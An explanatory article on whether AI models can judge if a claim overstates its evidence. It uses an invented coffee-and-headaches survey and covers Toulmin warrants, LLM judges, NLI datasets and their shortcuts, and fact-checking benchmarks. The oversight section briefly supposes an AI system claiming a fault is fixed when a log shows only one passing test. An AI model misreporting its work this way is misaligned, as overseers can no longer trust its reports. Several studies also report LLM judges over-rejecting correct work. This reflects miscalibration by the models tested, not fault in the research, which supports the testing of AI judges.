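# Can AI models reliably judge whether a claim exceeds its evidence?

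## When a claim says more than its evidence supports

A claim overstates its evidence when its wording is stronger, broader or more certain than the evidence supports. The claim may still be true. Referees look for overstatement in scientific papers, editors in news stories and auditors in company reports. Organisations now give some of this checking to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. How well the models do it depends on exactly what they are asked.

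Suppose a survey of 212 nurses at one hospital finds that those who drink more coffee report fewer headaches. (The survey is invented.) Somebody might write any of these sentences on the strength of it:

1. Among the 212 nurses surveyed, those who drank more coffee reported fewer headaches.
2. Nurses who drink more coffee have fewer headaches.
3. Drinking coffee reduces headaches in nurses.
4. Drinking coffee greatly reduces headaches in nurses.
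5. It is now proven that drinking coffee greatly reduces headaches.

Sentence 1 only reports the survey. Each later sentence goes slightly further than the one before, so a hurried reader could get from the first to the last without noticing that the claim has grown.

### How a claim overshoots

Sentence 2 widens the scope from 212 people at one hospital to nurses in general. Sentence 3 adds a causal claim, but the survey found only that coffee and fewer headaches went together. That could also happen because nurses prone to headaches avoid coffee, or because heavy coffee drinkers work easier shifts. Sentence 4 adds "greatly", a claim about size, but no one has given a figure to support it. Sentence 5 raises the certainty with "proven" and widens the scope again by dropping "in nurses".

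Overstatement by omission is harder to spot. Suppose the survey also covered days off sick with a headache, and found no difference between heavy and light coffee drinkers. A write-up that leaves this out overstates the evidence even if it contains only sentence 1, because that sentence, though accurate, gives the reader a stronger impression than the whole survey supports. A judge who sees only the sentence and an excerpt chosen to support it can't catch the omission.

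Researchers who ask models or people to look for overstatement use lists much like this one. The scoring rules in *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), which concerns claims drawn from data in open-ended research, penalise turning association into causation, generalising beyond the tested scope and ignoring important negative results. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers clinical claims backed by verbatim quotations, uses the labels "causal upgrade", "scope inflation" and "strength inflation". Strength inflation includes dropping a hedge, a word such as "may" or "suggests" that weakens the writer's commitment. If several labels fit, only the first in that order is applied, so sentence 5 would presumably be labelled a causal upgrade and its other excesses would not be counted. A separate label covers points that the quotation doesn't address. It would apply if a writer added that coffee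 works by narrowing blood vessels, which goes beyond the survey without exaggerating anything in it.

The judge instructions in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) include a useful rule that a paper does not support its authors' judgment by repeating it. If the nurses' report calls coffee "protective" on page 2 and again on page 9, the second mention adds no support.

These categories can overlap. If we delete "during night shifts" from the sentence "during night shifts, coffee drinkers report fewer headaches", one reader will say the scope is wider, because the sentence now covers more situations. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the removal of stated conditions as added strength. So a finding that models are bad at noticing one kind of overstatement can be applied to another study only after comparing the two studies' definitions.

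Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, suggests stating the claim that the evidence supports next to the stronger claim that it does not. This habit would make many overstatements visible. For the nurses, the two statements might be "coffee and fewer headaches went together at this hospital" and "we have not shown that giving nurses coffee would prevent headaches". An author who has already overstated a claim can gather more evidence, weaken the claim, narrow its scope or change its status, for example from a finding to a hypothesis. Li's paper is a conceptual framework and does not test whether the habit helps.

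### Truth and support

A claim is warranted if its evidence supports it as strongly as it is stated, whether or not it is true. Factuality is whether the claim is true, regardless of the evidence offered for it. A claim can therefore be warranted but false, or true but unwarranted. In the table below, the facts are assumed separately for each cell.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted by the survey** | "Among the 212 nurses surveyed, those who drank more coffee reported fewer headaches." | "Nurses at this hospital who drink more coffee tend to report fewer headaches", if the 212 were a random sample that happened, by bad luck, to be unlike their colleagues. |
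| **Not warranted by the survey** | "Drinking coffee reduces headaches in nurses", if a large trial elsewhere has shown that it does. | "Drinking coffee prevents all headaches." |

The most important case is a claim that is true but unwarranted. Suppose an author cites only a survey for a true causal claim, although a trial supports it. A fact-checker who knows about the trial should pass the claim, but a judge of support who has only the survey should not, because the survey gives no good reason to believe it. Another author who reasons from a survey to a cause in the same way may reach a false conclusion. If the first author cites the trial, the same sentence becomes warranted. Support is a relation between a claim and particular evidence, so a verdict on it means little unless one knows which evidence the judge had.

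This complicates testing a language model. The model learned a great deal about coffee and headaches in training, so it may judge whether a claim is true when the tester asked whether the evidence supports it. If all the warranted claims in a test are true and all the unwarranted ones are false, the tester cannot tell from the score which question the model answered.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for machine-learning papers in *RIGOURATE*. They find that claims in these papers are rarely false outright but often exceed the evidence, and their model scores the excess from 0 to 1. Other tests use natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

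### The step from evidence to claim

The survey supports sentence 1 but not sentence 3, even though nobody disputes its figures. The problem is the step from the figures to sentence 3. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin explained this kind of step by imagining someone who must defend an assertion. A challenger first asks "What have you got to go on?", and the defender answers with data. The challenger may accept the data and still ask "How do you get there?" More data will not help, because the challenger could ask the same question about them. The defender needs a general rule that permits the step from the data to the assertion.

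In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the rule connecting them is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Toulmin called the rule a "warrant". "Linking assumption" is plainer and less ambiguous, since philosophers also use "warrant" in a different sense. For Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism*, warrant is whatever quality of a belief makes the difference between knowledge and mere true belief.

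Some linking assumptions permit a conclusion outright, while others permit it only with a qualifier such as "probably" or "presumably", and only if no exception applies. *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) gives the rest of the Bermuda case. The rule fails if neither of Harry's parents was British or if Harry has changed nationality. Someone who has to justify the rule itself can cite the British Nationality Acts, which Toulmin called the rule's backing.

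For sentence 3, the linking assumption would be something like "if people who do more of a thing have less of a complaint, the thing reduces the complaint". Epidemiologists would not accept that. They would accept the weaker assumption that such a pattern makes a causal effect worth investigating, but it supports only a weaker claim. In much overstatement, the evidence is sound, but the author either relies on a linking assumption that the field rejects or drops the qualifier that came with an acceptable one.

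Hitchcock points out that authors usually leave unstated the assumption linking their evidence to their claim. There is seldom only one possible assumption, because rules of different generality could justify the same step from evidence to claim. A judge has to check whether any of these rules is established. People can find suitable rules, as Hitchcock readily did for 49 of 50 arguments randomly sampled from books in a university library. But a judge has to supply a rule before assessing it, and two competent judges may supply different ones, so even careful readers will still sometimes disagree about whether a claim exceeds its evidence.

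In *WarrantScore*, Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to judge how well evidence supports the claims in referees' reports on scientific papers. An existing measure counted the share of a referee's claims that came with any evidence. The team objected that a referee might recommend rejection because many studies have already examined the topic. That claim has evidence, but the assumption linking the two, that well-studied topics do not merit publication, is not very convincing. In their method, one model writes out a linking assumption, a second checks that it is acceptable, and a third rates its plausibility.

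On 50 reports, the simple share had a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings of how well the referee had backed up the comments. Weighting by plausibility raised it to 0.69, but random ratings typically gave 0.68, so little of the gain came from the model's ratings. On a larger set of 509 reports, the correlation was 0.10 for the simple share, 0.18 with the model's ratings and 0.09 with random ones, so the model's ratings carried some information there, though not much. Models can evidently write linking assumptions, but these results are weak evidence that they can tell good ones from bad.

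*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) starts from Plantinga's sense of warrant and grades a model's recommendation by how widely it holds up: not at all, in the stated situation but not in every more specific version of it, in all of those versions, or in related situations as well. To estimate the grade, the researchers ask the model the same question repeatedly, reword it without changing its meaning, make the situation more specific, and then change it to a related one. The grade depends on the first stage at which the model changes its choice. Higher grades were associated with more agreement among independent people for all seven models in that comparison, significantly so for six. But the procedure compares the model's answers only with one another, so a model consistently biased towards coffee could earn the top grade for recommending it without any check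 against outside evidence, such as a survey.

### Judges, critics and oversight

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to compare models and to filter their output, mostly because models produce text far faster than people can read it.

An AI critic looks for and describes faults in another model's output so that an overseer, often a person, can judge it. A bad critic misleads the overseer by reporting faults that don't exist or leaving out real ones.

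Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check alone, and using critics is one way to do it. If an AI system reports that it has fixed a fault, but the test log shows only that one test now passes, a person or another system has to notice that the log does not prove the fault is fixed.

### What "reliably" means

A model judges support reliably if it passes three tests:

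- It separates warranted claims from unwarranted ones.
- Its verdict follows the evidence and not the wording.
- Its threshold for objecting is neither too lax nor too strict.

The second test needs some care because rewording a sentence can change its claim. Deleting "may" from "coffee may reduce headaches" makes the claim stronger, so the verdict should change. Making the sentence more formal or putting it in a bullet point doesn't change the claim and shouldn't affect the verdict. If the sentence stays the same but a good randomised trial replaces the survey as evidence, the verdict should change.

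Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether LLM judges change their verdict when an edit makes a scientific claim broader or stronger, and keep it when an edit changes only the claim's format, register or word order. Three human annotators decided which edits really broadened or strengthened a claim, so the study did not rely on one model's opinion of another. That left 246 edits that should change a verdict and 96 that should not. The team collected graded verdicts from seven judges and set the cut-offs itself, so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. A judge that approved every claim would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so a high score on the first is not enough to show that a judge is reliable.

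The judges detected a stronger quantifier (a word such as "most" or "all") 44.5% of the time and a deleted hedge 21% of the time. These rates may be too low, because a judge can detect a change and still return the same verdict if its scale is too coarse to show it. The seven judges were also mostly small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which did best at 56.1%, so larger models may well do better.

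Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating a judge's threshold for rejecting claims from its ability to tell good claims from bad. The hit rate is the share of bad claims that the judge rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of good claims that it rejects. The ability to tell them apart, called sensitivity, is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), and the threshold, called the criterion, is c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A negative c means the judge is inclined to reject claims.

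One judge might reject 84% of overstated claims and 16% of warranted ones, while another rejects 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they distinguish the two kinds of claim about equally well, but the second rejects claims more readily. On an even mix of overstated and warranted claims, the second judge's accuracy is 74% and the first's is 84%, yet the second would look better to someone who counted only the overstatements caught.

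*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs on checking an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. In each of the 19 tasks, the recommendation was either correct or broke one criterion, and the models could always see the review that exposed the error. Overall, they caught at least 99% of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. When the recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully the assistant had checked it, the models caught errors at least as often, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose to 60% and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Some of the models treated a recommendation as wrong when it was only unproven.

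The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, went from rejecting 58% of correct work to rejecting 96% under the most elaborate account, while two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The nineteen tasks are an easy test of error-finding because the decisive evidence is in plain sight, and broken criteria are not the same as overstated claims. The detailed account cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero, but at the false-alarm rates above, that is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

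## Entailment: what natural language inference tests measure

Since 2005, researchers have run shared tests of whether software can tell what follows from a text. Most now take the form of natural language inference (NLI), and some systems that check claims against documents rely on models trained on NLI data. NLI labels are too coarse to separate a claim that slightly exceeds its evidence from one unrelated to it, although they resemble judgments of whether a text supports a claim.

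### What counts as entailment

PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge in 2005. Each item paired a text with a hypothesis, and the system had to decide whether the text entailed the hypothesis. The organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, wrote in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis's meaning from the text's. Later work usually quotes a 2006 wording, repeated in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, that a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would usually conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

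This is looser than entailment in logic, because readers may use common knowledge and the conclusion need not be certain. Under the 2005 rules, a hypothesis fails if any part of it can't be inferred, so one unsupported word such as "proven" should make a claim fail. But a very probable hypothesis passes. For example, one text describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. Annotators marked the hypothesis that he died in 1993 as true, although in theory he could have survived until 1994. Dagan and colleagues also told annotators to avoid pairs where the inference had some chance of being right but was not clearly very likely. Many overstated claims fit that description, so the challenge left them out.

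In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) objected to the words "most likely". Their counterexample is a text saying that John entered a raffle with a million tickets. A reader would infer that John most probably lost, but the text does not establish who won. They instead define entailment by whether a typical reader of the text "would be justified in inferring" the hypothesis, with no mention of probability. This is close to asking whether a claim is warranted. Given the raffle text, "John almost certainly lost" is warranted, but "John lost" overstates the evidence.

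Korman and colleagues also conclude that entailment depends on the reader. A chemist may infer that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green from a sentence about ferrous sulfate heptahydrate, but a reader without the linking assumption that these are the same compound may not.

### How the datasets were made

The 2005 challenge had only two answers, true and false. Later datasets split "false" into contradiction and neutral, giving the three labels now generally used. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise (formerly called the text), contradiction means that the premise rules out the hypothesis, and neutral covers everything else.

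The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) made this format popular. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed about 2,500 online workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true. The second example, which is neutral, is also a small overstatement because the original caption doesn't mention puppies or a stick. The method produced 570,152 caption pairs.

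Photo captions are short and literal, whereas MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Workers again wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. Only five of the genres have training data (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017), so researchers can test a model on both genres it has seen and genres it has not.

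For Adversarial NLI (2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues gave workers a passage and a target label and asked them to write a hypothesis that the current model would get wrong. Other people checked that the label was right. The team then trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The models the team tested when it released the dataset got fewer than half of the third-round items right.

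### Labelling the nurses' claims

We can apply the three labels to the invented survey of nurses. The premise is "Among the 212 nurses surveyed at one hospital, those who drank more coffee reported fewer headaches."

| Hypothesis | NLI label | Relation to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| "In the survey, heavier coffee drinkers reported fewer headaches." | Entailment | Warranted |
| "In the survey, heavier coffee drinkers reported more headaches." | Contradiction | Ruled out |
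| "Nurses who drink more coffee have fewer headaches." | Neutral | Slightly overstated |
| "It is now proven that drinking coffee greatly reduces headaches." | Neutral | Badly overstated |
| "The hospital has a new car park." | Neutral | Irrelevant |

The last three hypotheses get the same label, but an editor would change a few words in the third, ask for a different kind of study to support the fourth, and cut the fifth as off-topic. A model could score 100% on an NLI test without being able to tell these three apart.

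"Neutral" can even include warranted claims. Suppose the survey had covered 5,000 nurses drawn at random from the whole country. It would then be good evidence that nurses nationwide who drink more coffee tend to report fewer headaches. A strict annotator would still call that claim neutral, because a random sample can mislead, but an annotator who follows the "most likely true" wording would call it entailed. Most scientific claims go beyond their data in this way, so a judge that demands strict entailment will reject many well-supported claims.

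### Shortcuts

People who write many hypotheses on request fall into habits, and a model can learn those habits instead of the task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives about 33% accuracy, but it scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI. Workers asked for a contradiction often used a negative word such as "nobody". For entailment they chose more general words, such as "animal" and "outdoors", and for neutral they added details or purposes. The example captions in the SNLI instructions have the same features, so they may have encouraged these habits.

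This is a serious flaw in a judge of overstatement. A model that has learned to answer "neutral" whenever a hypothesis contains extra detail will seem to catch unsupported details, but it will also flag details that the evidence fully supports.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen looked for shortcuts that do use the premise. Their HANS test (2019) has 30,000 pairs, made from templates, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". The second hypothesis overstates its premise by dropping a condition. BERT, a leading language model of the time, got 84% on MultiNLI, but it had mostly learned to treat shared words as entailment. On HANS it was nearly always right when the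 hypothesis followed, but it got no more than about a fifth of the other pairs right for any of the three kinds of overlap tested.

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) comes closer to testing whether a model can judge how well a reason supports a claim. It gives the model a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the model must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

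BERT's best run got 77% on this task, three points below untrained people. To explain this score, Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested a version of BERT that saw only the two assumptions, with no claim or reason. It still reached 71%, and much of this came from simple cues such as the word "not". In 64% of items, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and choosing that assumption was correct in 61% of those items.

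The researchers then added a second version of each item, with the claim negated and the right and wrong assumptions swapped. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the assumption that all other search engines redirect to it becomes the right one. Every cue now appeared with the wrong answer as often as with the right one, and BERT's best run fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The earlier score was therefore almost no evidence of whether BERT could connect a reason to a claim.

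These experiments used models from 2018 and 2019, so they are weak evidence about today's models, but they remain a good guide to building tests. A test of support should include a version without the evidence, and pairs of examples in which the same claim has a different correct answer because the evidence differs.

### When people disagree about the label

Bowman and colleagues had four more people label each of about 57,000 SNLI pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. Agreement was lowest for neutral, the label that overstated claims usually receive. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

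Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that disagreement persists as more annotators join, and that it can't be explained as noise around one true label, as Choi (2026) reports in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*

The ChaosNLI dataset illustrates the disagreement with 100 labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, all chosen because only three of the original five annotators had agreed. In one pair, the premise is that Joseph Lister pioneered the use of carbolic acid to keep wounds clean and that James Young Simpson experimented with chloroform as an anaesthetic. The hypothesis clearly overstates this by claiming that they were the only people to use these substances for this purpose. Of the 100 annotators, 65 chose neutral, 21 contradiction and 14 entailment.

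Some of these disagreements are more about how to apply the labels than how to read the texts. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied two sets of MultiNLI pairs whose annotators had explained their choices. In groups of four annotators, all four chose the same label for 44% of the pairs in one set and 22% in the other. But annotators who chose different labels sometimes gave similar explanations. For example, two people might both point out that the premise never mentions something, but one labels the pair neutral and the other labels it a contradiction.

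So the "correct" label is often only the most popular one. A model that answers "neutral" to the Lister pair gets full marks, although a third of people chose something else, and a model that answers "contradiction" gets none. Comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers would be fairer. Where people split evenly, a test is little help in judging whether a model is right, and a perfect score may only mean that the model has learned to answer as the majority does.

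### Graded and defeasible versions

Two variants of the task, both from 2020, replace the three labels with a measure closer to strength of support. For *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Tongfei Chen and colleagues had people relabel about 61,000 SNLI pairs by estimating the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the hypothesis is true given the premise. Pairs with the same label often got quite different probabilities. The best models' estimates correlated well with people's, so models could make finer distinctions than the three labels allow.

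This would separate some of the nurses' claims, but probability isn't the same as support. "Some of the nurses own a phone" is almost certainly true with or without the survey. Support depends on how much the evidence changes the probability. One simple measure is P(H | E) − P(H), the probability of claim H given evidence E minus its probability without E. For the phones, the difference is about zero. For "drinking coffee reduces headaches in nurses", it is probably positive but small. That claim is overstated because its unqualified wording suggests a much higher final probability than the survey can justify.

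Defeasible NLI measures the direction of such a change. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger et al.) introduced the task, which adds a third sentence, called an update, to the premise and hypothesis. The model must judge whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For the nurses, the update "nurses who are prone to headaches avoid coffee" weakens the causal claim, and "a randomised trial found the same pattern" strengthens it. Models were much better at classifying updates than at writing them, and succeeded at most 68% of the time when asked to write one with a given effect.

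Writing a good weakening update is close to what a referee does, because both involve thinking of a fact that would undermine the inference from evidence to claim. But defeasible NLI does not test whether a model can judge how far to tone down a claim. A model can correctly label reverse causation as weakening the coffee claim and still be unable to tell whether the evidence supports "reduces" or only "may reduce".

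### Results from 2025 and 2026

Models trained on ordinary NLI data now do so well on SNLI and MultiNLI that the tests barely distinguish between them. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) checked how stable this success is by taking existing pairs and replacing one word that appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis, such as "girl", with another that fitted equally well. The replacement doesn't change the reasoning, so the label should stay the same.

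The models were about as accurate on individual variants as on the originals, but much less consistent across variants of the same pair. When a pair counted as solved only if the model also got a set share of its variants right, most models could match their original score only if that share was about half or less. So a model's verdict on a claim can depend on whether the study was about girls or boys. The comparison included only two LLMs, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, both fairly small and from 2024. On the original pairs, they scored up to 20 points lower than the specialised models.

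The variants still contained the old shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI ones. Zgreabăn and colleagues had kept these cues on purpose to make their test easy, which makes the inconsistency more striking.

Technical text is harder for models. De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, wrote 279 pairs based on sentences from abstracts in category theory, a branch of mathematics. They tried to make the inferences immediate, so that a reader could judge them without knowing what the terms meant. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, got between 71% and 91% right.

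Most of these models did poorly on neutral pairs. GPT-4 recognised 98% of entailments and 99% of contradictions but only 69% of neutral pairs, and Llama 3 recognised just 48% of neutral pairs. One cause was that models ignored stated conditions. For example, when the premise was that an object is known to have a property in one special case, and the hypothesis was that it is not known to have the property, models ignored the special case and labelled the pair a contradiction. A model that overlooks conditions will also miss claims that are broader than their evidence. But all ten models are old, and AI has become much better at mathematics since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

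### "Probably", "might" and "must"

A test from July 2026 comes closer to measuring overstated certainty. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) put 14,320 yes-or-no questions to 29 models. The questions covered valid inferences, such as from "must" to "probably", and invalid ones, such as from "might" to "probably" or from "probably" to "certain". Another invalid inference starts with two claims that are each probable and concludes that they are probably both true. Each question was asked in several ways, some of them negated ("Is it false that ...?").

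Many models were biased toward one answer. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, got 55% overall by nearly always answering yes. So the researchers used a stricter measure, the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where the right answer is yes and its accuracy on questions where it is no. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and coin-flipping scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models beat 0.5. The best was Gemma 4 31B at 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.57.

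The negated questions account for much of that poor result. "Does it not follow that ...?" is ambiguous in everyday English, where it often invites a yes, and the models together got only 29% of those questions right. Some of the answer key is also open to dispute. For example, if we know only that Savir might be at a party, is it false that Savir will probably be there? The key's answer is yes, but the evidence doesn't settle it. That answer equates "does not follow" with "is false", which the neutral label is meant to keep separate.

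The plainly worded questions are more informative:

| Model | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% |

Gemma did very well, but Sonnet was too lenient and accepted about a third of the steps it should have rejected. On these questions, 10 of the 29 models beat chance on both kinds of step. Of the 19 that failed, 17 had 14 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Hasan and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so a model that reasons before it answers may do better.

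### Using NLI models to check real claims

NLI models are small and take little compute to run, so it would be convenient if they could check claims in real documents. Two 2026 studies tried this and got poor results, only partly because of the models.

Both studies use macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of items that should have the label that the system gives it to. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If half the claims in a test lack evidence, a system that always answers "not enough evidence" gets 50% accuracy, but its macro-F1 over three labels is only 0.22.

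*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether machine-learning papers support 800 claims taken from referees' reports on them. The four possible labels are supported, partially supported, not supported and not determined. Three NLI models trained on MultiNLI, each combined with four ways of retrieving passages from the paper, scored a macro-F1 of at most 0.24 on every version of the test. The best LLM set-ups scored between 0.45 and 0.50 on the versions where the paper could settle the answer.

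One cause was that the NLI models could take at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, roughly three of the retrieved passages, while the LLMs got ten. The other was that the NLI models had only three labels, none of which was equivalent to "partially supported". That label meant that the paper supports only a weaker or narrower version of the claim, for instance because the claim leaves out a condition or a caveat, which is a good description of overstatement. It was the most common label, at 310 of the 800 claims, when the team labelled them according to how the papers' authors had replied to the referees.

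The gap between NLI models and LLMs is real but may be smaller than it looks. Two LLMs drafted the labels, a person settled their disagreements, and one of the two, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models tested. On a part of the test where every claim was supported, an LLM that was right 90% of the time had a macro-F1 of only 0.237, so a low score there is weak evidence of poor judgment. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues read 150 of the LLMs' errors on those supported claims and found that 83 came from excessive strictness. In these cases, the model had the right passage but did not label the claim fully supported because a small detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word.

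The second study, from November 2026, gives a reason to be careful about blaming a model for what the system around it does. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) tested 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, retrieving the five most relevant sentences from each claim's source. Of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, the NLI system identified only 5%, while three small LLMs that read the same sentences identified between 80% and 96%.

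The NLI model scored each sentence separately for entailment, contradiction and neutrality. The system then added up the entailment scores and the contradiction scores, giving more weight to more relevant sentences, and ignored the neutral scores. It answered "support" if entailment made up at least 52% of the combined total and "contradict" if contradiction did. It could answer "not enough evidence" only when the two were almost equal. For one claim, the model put 97% of its weighted probability on neutral, but the system still answered "support" because entailment scored slightly higher than contradiction.

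In 61.5% of the cases where the system missed a lack of evidence, the model put more than 90% of the probability on neutral. The model had in effect given the right answer, and the system discarded it. The researchers ignored neutral scores because one sentence may prove a claim while the other four are irrelevant. But they chose the method and the 52% threshold on a set of 166 claims that all had enough evidence. Answering "not enough evidence" was always an error on that set, so the tuning could only push the system towards a definite verdict.

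Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues then combined the NLI system with each of three LLMs, accepting a verdict only if both agreed and otherwise answering "not enough evidence". All three LLMs did worse in combination than alone. The best of them, Qwen3 8B, fell from a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.74, because disagreement with the NLI system changed 133 of Qwen's correct verdicts to "not enough evidence" and corrected only 11 of its mistakes.

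## Sufficiency: can a model tell that the evidence is not enough

Sometimes the evidence offered for a claim doesn't settle it either way. Fact-checking datasets have a label for this, usually "not enough information" (NEI), which resembles the neutral label in natural language inference (NLI). Models err both by giving definite verdicts when the evidence is insufficient and by asking for more evidence when they already have enough.

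### From claim to verdict

Suppose a system has to check the claim "drinking coffee reduces headaches in nurses". It searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a database of research abstracts, and keeps the few passages most relevant to the claim. These passages form the evidence packet. A model, called the judge, reads the claim and the packet and gives a verdict. In some systems, a program also checks the verdict against fixed rules, for example that the judge must cite at least one passage that supports the verdict.

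The right verdict depends on what is in the packet, whereas a dataset's label normally reflects everything the annotators could find.

Much of the research uses three datasets. FEVER (2018) has 185,445 claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia, labeling each one supported, refuted or "not enough info" (NEI). They also marked the sentences that support or refute a claim. NEI means that Wikipedia doesn't settle the claim, even if other sources do. SciFact (2020) has 1,409 scientific claims, which experts checked against the abstracts of research papers using the same three verdicts.

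AVeriTeC (2023) consists of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. Annotators recorded each check as a series of questions with answers from the web. It has a fourth verdict, for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The other two datasets have no label for cherry-picking, which overstates by omission.

### Why near misses are hard

Insufficient evidence is easy to recognise when it is off topic. If the only passage in the packet is about hospital car parks, almost any model can classify it as insufficient to settle a claim about coffee. The survey of 212 nurses is much harder to reject because it matches everything in the claim except the word "reduces".

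*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 65 "not enough info" (NEI) claims from FEVER and its harder successor, FEVER 2.0. The system first searched a small collection of passages. It got only 1 of 39 claims wrong when the collection had nothing on the subject, but 15 of 26 wrong when the collection held the evidence for a closely related claim.

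The team then let the system search all of Wikipedia, which covers almost every subject. The system got 14 of the 65 claims right, down from 49, and nearly all its errors were definite verdicts. Some of those verdicts may have been justified, because the annotators could have missed relevant sentences and the team did not check. Still, search engines are built to return the most relevant passages, so in real use most insufficient evidence will be closely related to the claim without settling it. A test that pairs claims with unrelated passages will therefore make a model look much better at recognizing insufficient evidence than it is.

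Competent judges can also disagree when the evidence supports almost all of a claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), by the same team, gives the example of a claim that two named men got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence passage describes the bacon-throwing and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The 9B model answered "supported" and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27B model from the same family answered "not enough information" (NEI). The dataset's label is "supported", although on a strict reading the larger model's answer is defensible because the passage doesn't identify the men.

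### Claims that a database cannot settle

*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 80 real databases on subjects such as crime and school enrolment. The average database has 11 tables and 4.6 million records, far more than a model can read, so the model has to query it in SQL, the standard language for databases, and judge the claim from the results.

GPT-5 wrote the claims, including three kinds of "not enough information" (NEI) claim. Some are about things the database doesn't record, such as a claim that most families in a Californian town choose homeschooling. Others are opinions, and the rest are guesses about what would have happened if something had been different.

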